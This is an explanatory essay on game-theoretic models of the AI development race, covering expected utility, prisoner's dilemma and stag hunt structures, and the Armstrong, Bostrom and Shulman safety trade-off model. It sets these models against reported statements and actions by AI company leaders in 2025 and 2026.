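# Nonlinear payoffs and inconsistent preferences in models of the AI race

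## The behaviour to be explained and the terms needed

An AI race is a competition in which developers (firms, laboratories or states) gain by reaching an AI capability before their rivals and can go faster by accepting more risk. Economists and game theorists model such races with tools from an older literature on patent races, in which firms compete to be first with an invention. They add the possibility of a catastrophe, absent from patent races, that any developer's work can cause and that would harm every developer.

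The models have to explain why leaders of several developers put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, say they would slow down if their rivals did, and keep building. Actors with consistent aims and simple payoffs (what they receive from an outcome, in money, power or progress) might do the same in their place. Another possible explanation is that the payoffs drive this behaviour, because whoever finishes first takes nearly everything. Or the people and organisations may have contradictory preferences. Which explanation is right affects which remedies would work. An agreement with inspections can help developers who would honour a pause if they could see others honouring it, but it does much less for a developer that will want to break any promise when it falls due.

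### What developers have said and done

On 17 September 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, as Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025). In a Bloomberg interview of June 2026, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he gave a range of 10 to 25 per cent for a collapse of civilisation, and argued that Anthropic lowers that chance more than it raises it. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports other estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, has given a figure as high as 20 per cent, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated 10 to 20 per cent.

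These numbers measure different things. Hubinger's is the chance of extinction by a given date, while Amodei's covers any civilisation-scale disaster and has no date. They are personal guesses, and some listeners have dismissed such warnings as marketing, but these caveats do not easily account for estimates this high. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, compares them with the standard used by bridge engineers, who aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. A 10 per cent risk is ten thousand times that. Some of the developers' own leaders do not defend such a risk. *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, in The Business Times, quotes a September 2026 interview in which Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, called a one-in-ten risk of everyone dying within the decade unacceptable.

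In June 2025, Musk explained why he was building AI despite fearing it. He said he had been dragging his feet because he worried about making the Terminator films real, but then concluded that the technology was coming whether he worked on it or not. He could be "a spectator or a participant", and he preferred to participate.

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, took a question at the World Economic Forum in Davos about whether he would support a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. "I think so," he answered. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) read the exchange as a sign that each firm's wish to slow down depends on its rivals slowing down too.

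Over the following months this conditional wish became something close to an industry position. By late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately developing more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and Amodei was careful to say that it does not mean halting technical progress. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* sets out the plan's three steps:

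- outside evaluators with the access of employees;
- coordination among the leading developers in democratic countries;
- international coordination that includes authoritarian governments.

Altman promised to adopt the evaluators, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis approved of the direction but said the details needed work. Anthropic committed to the first step, which concerns inspection, without waiting for anyone, as AFP reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). The steps that would limit everyone's speed depend on other people's consent.

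The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Each promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. The one-page accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it contains no penalties and no rule on who picks the auditors. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord also doesn't address how fast developers go. For a race, this omission is more serious.

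On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed such a rule. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. They also disclosed that in September, to improve safety and security, OpenAI had suspended work on training and testing its strongest models, at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). OpenAI gave that disadvantage as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be careful without falling behind competitors (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has also decided to publish its own perplexity scores over time,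 although they are commercially sensitive.

Meanwhile, AI companies kept raising money. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus for its stock-market listing, described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. OpenAI was then seeking at least $30 billion of private funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and xAI had raised $20 billion in a single round. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that Anthropic was planning for tenfold growth in computing power every year.

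Work at Anthropic did not slow down during the calls for pacing either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data that Anthropic had given it access to, and reported in November that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Amodei's essay had appeared while METR was still working on the review.

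### The patterns a model must fit

A model of the AI race has to explain why developers race even though they acknowledge the danger. A model in which developers think the technology is safe can easily produce reckless behaviour, but it would explain little about Anthropic or OpenAI.

The model also has to produce conditional restraint, meaning developers who would stop if the others stopped and otherwise go on. Developers do give up some payoff alone, for a few weeks or on one product, but they want others to join them in a lasting slowdown. OpenAI paused for a time on its own. Anthropic has delayed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, and Amodei told Bloomberg that withholding the Mythos model from general release had hurt the company commercially.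 A model with a small amount of unilateral caution therefore fits the facts better than one in which every developer always moves as fast as it can.

Many accounts of racing also predict that a developer takes more risk when it falls behind. The support for this is mostly theoretical, and even the theory needs careful interpretation. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a strategy for two firms in which the firm that is behind always develops at full speed, while the leader develops to a chosen distance beyond a safety threshold and then waits. Only the leader's position creates danger in their model, so the follower's speed adds no danger until it overtakes. Developing faster when behind is different from cutting corners on safety, and only evidence of cut corners would confirm the prediction.

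The remaining behaviour to explain is that developers have made safety pledges and later rewritten them. A model with no passage of time cannot reproduce this.

### Utility and its axioms

Utility is a number for how much an actor values an outcome. It need not be money and it need not be selfish; someone who cares only about the survival of strangers has a utility too. What makes it more than a ranking is that choices under risk follow its average. Expected-utility maximisation is choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility:

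EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, p₁, p₂ and so on their probabilities, and u the utility of each.

Suppose a developer assigns a value of 0 to a catastrophe, 1 to its own safe success, and 0.7 to a world in which everybody pauses. If racing leads to catastrophe with probability 0.25 and to safe success otherwise, its expected utility is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. This is higher than 0.7, so the developer races. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.35, the expected utility of racing falls to 0.65 and the developer prefers the pause.

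A stated risk of 10 to 25 per cent does not by itself show that anyone is irrational, because a consistent actor accepts a risk p whenever it values the pause at less than 1 − p. The surprising part may be the value placed on pausing. Valuing the paused world at 0.7 means being indifferent between having it for certain and taking a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. Someone who values it at 0.99 will not accept a risk above 1 per cent.

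In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions under which a number of this kind exists. In the usual modern statement, the conditions are four axioms that an actor's preferences must satisfy.

- **Completeness.** Of any two options, the actor prefers one or is indifferent. Example: a board can compare a March release at 5 per cent risk with a June release at 2 per cent, even if it calls the result a tie.
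- **Transitivity.** An actor that prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C. Example: a developer that ranks a joint pause above a joint race, and a joint race above pausing alone, must rank a joint pause above pausing alone.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Example: people who value their lives highly still cross a road to buy a newspaper, because the chance of death is small enough.
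- **Independence.** Mixing two options with the same third possibility, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. Example: a developer that prefers a joint pause to a joint race still prefers it if a coin toss may hand the whole decision to a regulator in either case.

An actor that satisfies all four axioms chooses as though it were maximising expected utility. Only the zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so catastrophe can be set at 0 and success at 1 without loss of generality. Continuity is the hardest axiom to satisfy when extinction is a possible outcome, because a person who refuses any risk of extinction, however small and whatever the gain, violates it. Developers who quote double-digit risks and continue their work clearly do accept some risk.

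The theorem concerns choices at a single moment. To be consistent over a race lasting years, preferences must also not reverse merely because time has passed.

### Nash equilibrium

Expected utility describes one actor facing chance, but in a race the result also depends on rivals' choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no actor gains by changing its own strategy alone. For example, everyone driving on the left is a Nash equilibrium, because a driver who switches sides alone risks a crash.

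The table shows the utility of one of two developers, the one choosing the row. The rival's payoffs are symmetric, and the numbers are only illustrative.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | r | 1 |

Both developers do better if both pause (utility 3) than if both race (utility 1). The equilibria depend on r, the utility of racing while the rival pauses. With r = 4, a developer whose rival has paused gains by racing, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With r = 2, neither developer wants to break a joint pause or to pause alone, so the game is a coordination problem with two equilibria, a good one in which both pause and a bad one in which both race.

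The Davos remarks fit both r = 4 and r = 2. Preferring that everyone pauses means preferring 3 to 1, whatever r is. Amodei's stress on enforcement also fits both, because enforcement stops cheating if r = 4 and reassures each side that it will not end up with 0 if r = 2. Axios describes the developers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, but in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* the answer depends on the risk. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Much of the disagreement about whether voluntary pacing can work is about which of these conditions holds now.

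### Three meanings of "nonlinear"

People who say that racing comes from nonlinear payoffs can mean quite different things.

A prize may depend on rank. Suppose two developers score 101 and 100 on the test that customers care about. If revenue is proportional to the score, they get 50.2 and 49.8 per cent of the market. If the best model takes all, the first developer gets the whole market with a lead of one point. Contest functions lie between these extremes. They are formulas that turn rivals' efforts or positions into each one's chance of winning or share of the prize. Gan uses one, as do Fudenberg and Koh in the leading example of *Racing to Ruin*. The nonlinearity here comes from how markets or governments hand out rewards, and an actor with ordinary preferences responds to it.

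Utility may also be curved, so that an actor values extra units of wealth or power unequally. Suppose three developers can each take 40 per cent of a market for certain or an even chance of all or none of it. The first values each point of market share equally, so it takes the gamble, which averages 50 per cent. The second's utility is the square root of its share, so it takes the certain share, which is worth √40, or about 6.3, while the gamble is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. The third's utility is the square of its share, so it gambles, because the gamble is worth 0.5 × 100² = 5,000 and the certain share 40² = 1,600. It would gamble even against a certain 70 per cent, worth 4,900. All three satisfy the four axioms, which do not restrict how utility curves with money or power.

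Some pairs of choices between gambles fit no utility curve, even though each choice looks sensible by itself. Suppose a developer takes a certain $3 billion over an 80 per cent chance of $4 billion, and then takes a 20 per cent chance of $4 billion over a 25 per cent chance of $3 billion. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice means that u(3) is greater than 0.8·u(4). The second means that 0.2·u(4) is greater than 0.25·u(3), and multiplying both sides by four makes 0.8·u(4) greater than u(3), which contradicts the first. The second pair of options is the first pair with every probability divided by four, so the developer has violated independence.

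The French economist Maurice Allais described choices like these in 1953. An actor can make them if the weights it gives to probabilities are not proportional to the probabilities themselves. Suppose it treats 80 per cent as 60, 25 per cent as 29, and 20 per cent as 26, but values money in proportion to the amount. The first comparison is then 3 against 2.4 and the second is 1.04 against 0.87, which reproduces both choices.

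Winner-take-all prizes and curved utility are compatible with expected-utility maximisation, but unequal weighting of probabilities is not. An economist can therefore explain much racing behaviour with "nonlinear payoffs" while still assuming that actors have consistent preferences.

### Inconsistency, error and enmity

A developer has inconsistent preferences if, for instance, it decides in January that it would rather pause in December, but in December, having learned nothing new, would rather carry on. A developer that changes its mind because the facts have changed is still consistent. Amodei did not think that slowing down made much sense in 2023 and argues for it now. This change is consistent if his reason is the one Sharma (2026) gives in *From AI race to AI brakes*: the models of 2023 could not operate coherently as autonomous agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks,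 and current ones provide far more evidence of what can go wrong.

A developer with consistent preferences can still race because it is mistaken about the risk. Suppose it values the paused world at 0.9 and thinks the risk of racing is 2 per cent. Racing is then worth 0.98 to it, so it races. If the true risk is 20 per cent, racing is worth only 0.8 and it should have paused. Better information would have changed this developer's behaviour, but may not help an actor whose preferences conflict.

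Two of the developers' justifications are beliefs in this sense. Musk argues that his staying out would change nothing. Amodei argues that Anthropic's presence makes a catastrophe less likely, and if he is right, a developer that cares only about safety should take part. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that optimism and habituation to risk may explain much of what the leaders say, but a belief held for bad reasons is still not a contradictory preference.

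Observers also readily mistake dislike of a rival's success for irrationality. Amodei has written that not building AI may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He has also warned that China could gain "geopolitical dominance" if the United States held back and China then broke an agreement. Modellers call the strength of this dislike enmity, meaning how much worse a rival's safe success is for an actor than its own. If catastrophe is worth 0 and the actor's own safe success is worth 1, an enmity of e makes the rival's safe success worth 1 − e. Suppose a developer must either stand aside while its rival succeeds safely, or race, with a probability p of catastrophe and its own safe success otherwise. Racing is worth 1 − p, so the developer races whenever p is smaller than e. At an enmity of 0.3 it accepts every risk in Amodei's range of 10 to 25 per cent, and at 0.05 it rejects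 them all. The preference satisfies the axioms whether one thinks it petty or, where the rival is a dictatorship, prudent.

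## How consistent actors with simple payoffs come to race

A developer that dislikes a rival's success can accept a large risk of catastrophe without any flaw in its preferences. That calculation treated the risk as fixed, but in a race the developers partly choose it. They can drop safety work to move faster, and when one does, the others have more reason to follow. Game theorists have built several models on this idea. The actors in them have consistent preferences and value each extra unit of money or power equally. They only have to prefer winning to losing, and they can still end up running risks that each would rather avoid.

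### Trading safety for the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so giving up 0.1 of safety helps a team as much as 0.1 of extra capability. The number μ represents the importance of skill, because when it is large, differences in capability decide most races and reducing safety helps a team little.

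Only the winner's AI matters. It is safe with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s. As above, a team gets utility 1 if its own AI wins and is safe, 1 − e if another team's AI wins and is safe, and 0 if there is a catastrophe, where e is enmity and lies between 0 and 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then face the same problem, so we look for a Nash equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find it, suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε.

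1. The team's score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth s to the team, because its AI works with probability s. Letting another team win is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the better chance of winning is worth ε·se/μ.
3. If the team wins, a catastrophe is now more likely by ε. It wins with probability 1/n, so this costs it ε/n.

The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

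se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

This holds when μ is below en. When μ is at least en, a team would lose at least as much as it gained by cutting safety, even from full safety, so every team chooses s = 1. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − s.

With μ = 1, e = 1 and two teams, the equilibrium safety s is 0.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent. Each team wins half the time, and half of its wins end in catastrophe, so its expected utility is 0.25. If both teams took every precaution, each would have an expected utility of 0.5, but either could then gain by cutting its safety alone. If one team drops its safety from 1 to 0.9, it wins 59.5 per cent of the time and its expected utility rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54, while the careful team's falls to about 0.41. The careful team then has a reason to cut too. With five teams, the equilibrium safety is 0.2, the risk is 80 per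 cent, and each team's expected utility is 0.04, compared with 0.2 under full safety.

If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety and the risk vanishes. Five teams still run a risk of 60 per cent, even though a losing team keeps half the value of a safe success. At e = 0 no team cuts corners, however many there are. To produce a race, the model therefore needs a payoff that depends on who finishes first, but the winner does not have to take everything.

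Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of catastrophe when μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
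| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take more risk because they have little hope of winning otherwise, so the danger comes from races in which every team happens to be weak. When capabilities are public, it comes from close races. If the leader has safety s and is ahead of the second team by Δ, the second team can overtake only by cutting its safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader is therefore secure only if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e. At e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 is secure only if its safety is at most 0.1.

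Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information makes races more dangerous. *Information Hazards in AI Races* later qualified this with a model in which rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart and cut more corners if they learn that they are close. The overall effect therefore depends on which they are likely to learn. In 2013 it was reasonable to assume that AI teams did not know their own capability, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Developers can now compare released models on public tests, so the race is closer to the case in the right-hand column of the table.

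Teams in this model choose how carefully to build, but not whether to build. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, object that the model leaves out the incentives behind the decision to invest. When a developer says it would pause if others did, it is describing a choice that the 2013 model does not include.

### Building or pausing

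The simplest game with that choice has two developers, who each either build or pause. If both pause, the utility is 0. Winning the race safely is worth W, losing it to a safe rival is worth L, and a catastrophe is worth D, a negative number. The first AI causes a catastrophe with probability q.

If only one developer builds, its expected utility is (1 − q)W + qD, and the other's is (1 − q)L + qD. If both build, they are equally likely to finish first, so each has an expected utility of (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD.

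A developer whose rival builds gains (1 − q)(W − L)/2 by building too. This is positive whenever catastrophe is less than certain, so building is always the best reply to building. If the rival pauses, building is better than pausing only when (1 − q)W is greater than q|D|, that is, when q is below the threshold

q* = W/(W + |D|).

Below q*, each developer builds regardless of what the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma as long as both would have been better off pausing. Above q*, it is a coordination problem in which both pausing and both building are equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to chase a hare alone.

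If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, q* is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. The table gives one developer's expected utility on either side of that threshold, with W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9.

| | Risk of 5% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the rival pauses | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| It pauses, the rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

If catastrophe is worth 0 and safe success is worth 1, a ratio of nine to one means valuing the paused world at 0.9. Amodei puts the risk between 10 and 25 per cent, and anyone who shares that estimate and values the paused world at 0.9 is at or beyond the threshold. People who hold such views and call the race a prisoner's dilemma are mistaken, because their views imply a stag hunt.

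The ratio of nine to one is an assumption about values, though, and developers' values may differ. A laboratory's founder may see winning as the chance to shape the whole future to his or her own ideals, which could make W as large as |D|. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure ageing may regard a long pause as a death sentence for people who are already old, and so have a strong reason to build even without rivals. If W equals |D|, q* is 50 per cent, and a risk of 25 per cent leaves the developer in a prisoner's dilemma. Losing to a rival with similar values may also be tolerable. With L = 0 instead of −1 and the other numbers unchanged, q* is still 10 per cent, but below a risk of about 5 per cent both developers prefer racing each other to both pausing, so there is no dilemma.

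Rivals may also have different thresholds. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent, one developer's q* is 10 per cent and the other's is 50 per cent. The second builds whatever the first does. Since building is always the best reply to building, the first builds too, and joint restraint is no longer an equilibrium. So one developer that values winning highly enough can keep a more cautious one in the race.

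Even where both developers are above the threshold, each has to judge what the other will do. Pausing is the better choice if the rival is likely enough to pause too, and the required probability falls as the risk rises. With the numbers in the table, it is 81 per cent at a risk of 12 per cent, 44 per cent at a risk of 20 per cent, and 33 per cent at a risk of 25 per cent.

This bears on a dispute about whether countries should race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the advocates' case as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all of the thinking humans do.) They reply that advocates underrate the dangers of racing, that the winner may not come to dominate the loser, that racing is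 justified only if the rival is certain to race, which is not the case, and that a country can influence whether its rival races. The last point is strong, but requiring certainty is too demanding. In the example with a 20 per cent risk, a country that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to race does better by racing.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon, of the policy research institute RAND, modelled the choice facing two countries such as the United States and China. They assumed that one of the two will build AGI in any case, so each country chooses only between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that builds AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which stands for the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a probability x, less than one half, of finishing first.

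If both countries keep to the baseline, each expects (A + B)/2. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is positive and a coordination game, in which joint restraint is also stable, if it is negative. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the game changes type at c = 2. If its rival accelerates, a country bears c either way and always gains by accelerating too. A joint race is therefore an equilibrium at every level of danger.

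Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on several simplifications, including that both countries hold the same view of the risks and that the cost is the same whether one or both accelerate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similar division from a harsher starting point, a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries sabotage each other. Powerful new weapons and the option of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry worse, and conditions for cooperation appear only once Root adds cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment.

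### When a worse catastrophe does not deter

In all these games a sufficiently large danger makes joint restraint possible. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way the size of the danger makes no difference. Two countries are close to deploying AGI, which is worth V. Deployment costs I and goes safely with probability π. The follower gets a share S of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero, and a catastrophe costs each country D, written here as a positive number. The payoffs are:

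Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both lines contain the term (1 − π)D, because a catastrophe caused by the leader also ruins the follower. The term therefore cancels when a country compares leading with following, leaving (1 − 2S)πV − I. The country prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

D does affect whether deployment is worthwhile, because the leader's own payoff is positive only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the values of V between these two thresholds the "suicide region". In this region, each country deploys to avoid being second, even though deploying has a negative expected value for it.

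Suppose I = 1, π = 0.8, S = 0 and D = 20. A country then prefers leading to following once AGI is worth more than 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 6.25. At V = 4 the leader expects −1.8 and the follower −4, so both countries want to lead. If D doubles to 40, the lower threshold stays at 1.25 and the upper one rises to 11.25, so the greater danger widens the suicide region without deterring either country. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the cost of war counts against attacking and doesn't cancel out of the comparison.

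The result follows from the algebra, but the comparison leaves out the case in which neither country deploys and each gets 0, which is better than −1.8. Tan omits this case on purpose, because the model starts from a race in which the rival's acceleration is a given. The same cancellation occurs in the build-or-pause game when the rival builds, so the gain from joining in does not depend on D, but D counts in full when the rival pauses. Tan's conclusion that the scale of the disaster cannot deter therefore applies to an actor convinced that its rival will go ahead, and becomes weaker as the actor becomes less sure of this.

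It also requires that a second developer add no danger of its own. In the build-or-pause game with a 20 per cent risk, suppose each developer's system can independently cause a catastrophe, even if it arrives second. Two builders then create a risk of 36 per cent. Joining a rival who builds is worth 0.36 × (−9), or −3.24, while standing aside is still worth −2.6. With these payoffs, a developer prefers to stay out at any risk above about 11 per cent, whatever its rival does, and joint restraint is the only equilibrium. The case for racing against a rival therefore depends heavily on the technical question of whether a late or losing system can be as dangerous as the winner's.

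Tan's model also covers developers who think they are safer than their rivals. If a country rates its own chance of a safe deployment at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, the terms with D no longer cancel, and leading is worth an extra D × (0.8 − 0.7), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With D = 20 the premium is 2, more than the cost of deployment, so the country would deploy even if AGI had no economic value. The more such an actor fears a catastrophe, the sooner it wants to deploy. Tan sees this reasoning in Amodei, Musk and Altman. An actor can hold the belief consistently and may be right, but if two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong.

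A cost that only the leader pays does not cancel either. Tan proposes that a country or company deposit money before deployment and forfeit the money if it deploys without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2D, the combined loss of both countries, to delay deployment until it benefits the two taken together. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit enough to match the loss from global ruin and recommends smaller deposits as a partial deterrent.

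Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that firms race at negative expected value, but in their model whether this happens depends on the number of firms. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom". When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and both the pace of the industry and the risk rise. Reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff for a firm only below a critical market size, but firms still race above it, where the payoff is negative.

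In an account published by the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), Wioletta Dziuda explained why firms join the race. A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is Tan's reasoning applied to companies, except that the danger grows as more of them join.

Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses once the field passes the critical size. In a field with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of them on precautions. Restricting computing power might therefore backfire in a concentrated industry but help in a crowded one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm that can credibly commit to going slower may lead its rivals to slow down, leaving all of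 them better off. This gives a self-interested firm a reason to ask for regulation while it invests heavily in development, since common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

### Small additions to a shared risk

These games have a few large players who each noticeably affect the outcome. Most of the people who build AI are engineers, managers or investors with a small part in it, and racing can be even easier for them to justify. In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace considers a person who must either deploy the largest model so far or try to call the project off. The person believes that models become a threat to humanity at some scale, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this model is large enough to be one. Calling off the project would badly damage the person's career.

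If this person values the future of humanity at ten times his or her career, a 1 per cent risk to that future is as bad as losing a tenth of the career. Deploying is the better choice unless calling off the project would do less damage than that. To give up an entire career over a 1 per cent risk, the person would have to value humanity's future at more than a hundred careers. In Grace's other example, a client can use an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000, and believes that handing resources to such systems is slowly taking power away from people. One client's contribution to the problem is tiny, and few people would pay $9,900 to avoid it.

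People have even less reason to refuse to build a dangerous system if they believe someone else will build it anyway. If the person in the first example is 90 per cent sure that a competitor will deploy an equally dangerous model at the same time, refusing lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points rather than 1, and the future has to be worth a thousand careers to justify it. Musk used this argument when he said that the technology was coming with or without him. The argument may be false for a developer well ahead of the rest, whose withdrawal would gain time. But when many people accept it and build the system, they make it true for each other.

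A company can reason in the same way about its share of the total risk. Suppose the work of five equal developers already creates a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. Each has a 20 per cent chance of winning and values its own safe success at 1, a rival's at 0.5 and a catastrophe at 0. Its expected utility is 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 0.48. If one developer cuts corners, it can double its chance of winning to 40 per cent while raising the total risk to only 21 per cent. Its expected utility rises to 0.79 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), about 0.55. If all five do this, the risk reaches 25 per cent, their chances of winning are equal again, and each expects 0.45, less than at the start. Each developer then weighs its next cut against this higher level of risk.

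An externality is a harm that a decision causes to people who have no part in making it. The hazard externality is the part of the added catastrophe risk that falls on others, which a developer leaves out of its calculation. In the example, each developer counts its own loss from the extra point of risk but ignores the loss to its four rivals and everybody else.

*What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) described a situation in which everyone may privately think the race is madness and nobody wants to be the one urging caution. In a reply posted below the essay, the commentator Matthew Barnett disputed that AI developers face a problem of this kind. He argued that a factory's pollution can fall on others, but AI developers would die in an extinction along with everyone else. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and new medicines, would also reach far beyond the company that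 finished first. On this view, each developer's private calculation already resembles society's, and those who press on do so because they think the risk is lower or the benefits greater.

In Armstrong's model, Barnett is in effect claiming that e is small, and the race does disappear if e is small enough. But a company whose models fall a few months behind may lose its profits and then its independence, and some founders and governments fear what a rival would do with the power AI gives them. Each of these makes e large even if the medicines reach everybody. A developer's fear of its own death also doesn't account for the deaths of others, unless it values their lives as it values its own.

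The two accounts predict different behaviour. If developers want restraint but would lose out by slowing down alone, they should ask for rules that slow everyone down and keep going in the meantime. If Barnett is right, a developer that becomes more worried should slow down without waiting for others. When he wrote, in May 2025, there was little sign of developers asking for such rules. By September 2026 leaders and researchers at the laboratories were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint across the field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs seems "absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". These appeals, made while development continued, are closer to what the game theorists would expect. However, public appeals are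 easy to make, and differences in how developers judge the risk may still explain why some are keener on rules than others.

### Speed, and the missing restraint

Simple payoffs and consistent preferences can thus explain why developers who fear a catastrophe and want a joint pause keep building. They are worse at explaining how fast developers build. The teams in Armstrong's model choose a level of safety once, and the players in the two-by-two games choose between building and pausing. These games do not distinguish a company that doubles its computing power in a year from one that multiplies it by ten. Gan treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and asks how much of the speed it explains. The answer depends on how the prize is divided between the winner and the rest.

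The models also don't explain why developers fail to settle on restraint where it is an equilibrium. In a stag hunt, both developers prefer the joint pause, and consistent actors who could talk to each other and watch each other's progress seem well placed to choose it. Fudenberg and Koh point out that Armstrong's model is static, so it leaves out what rivals can observe and how they coordinate over time. A developer in a single-move game cannot stop for a month to see whether its rival stops too, or lose patience when the rival doesn't.

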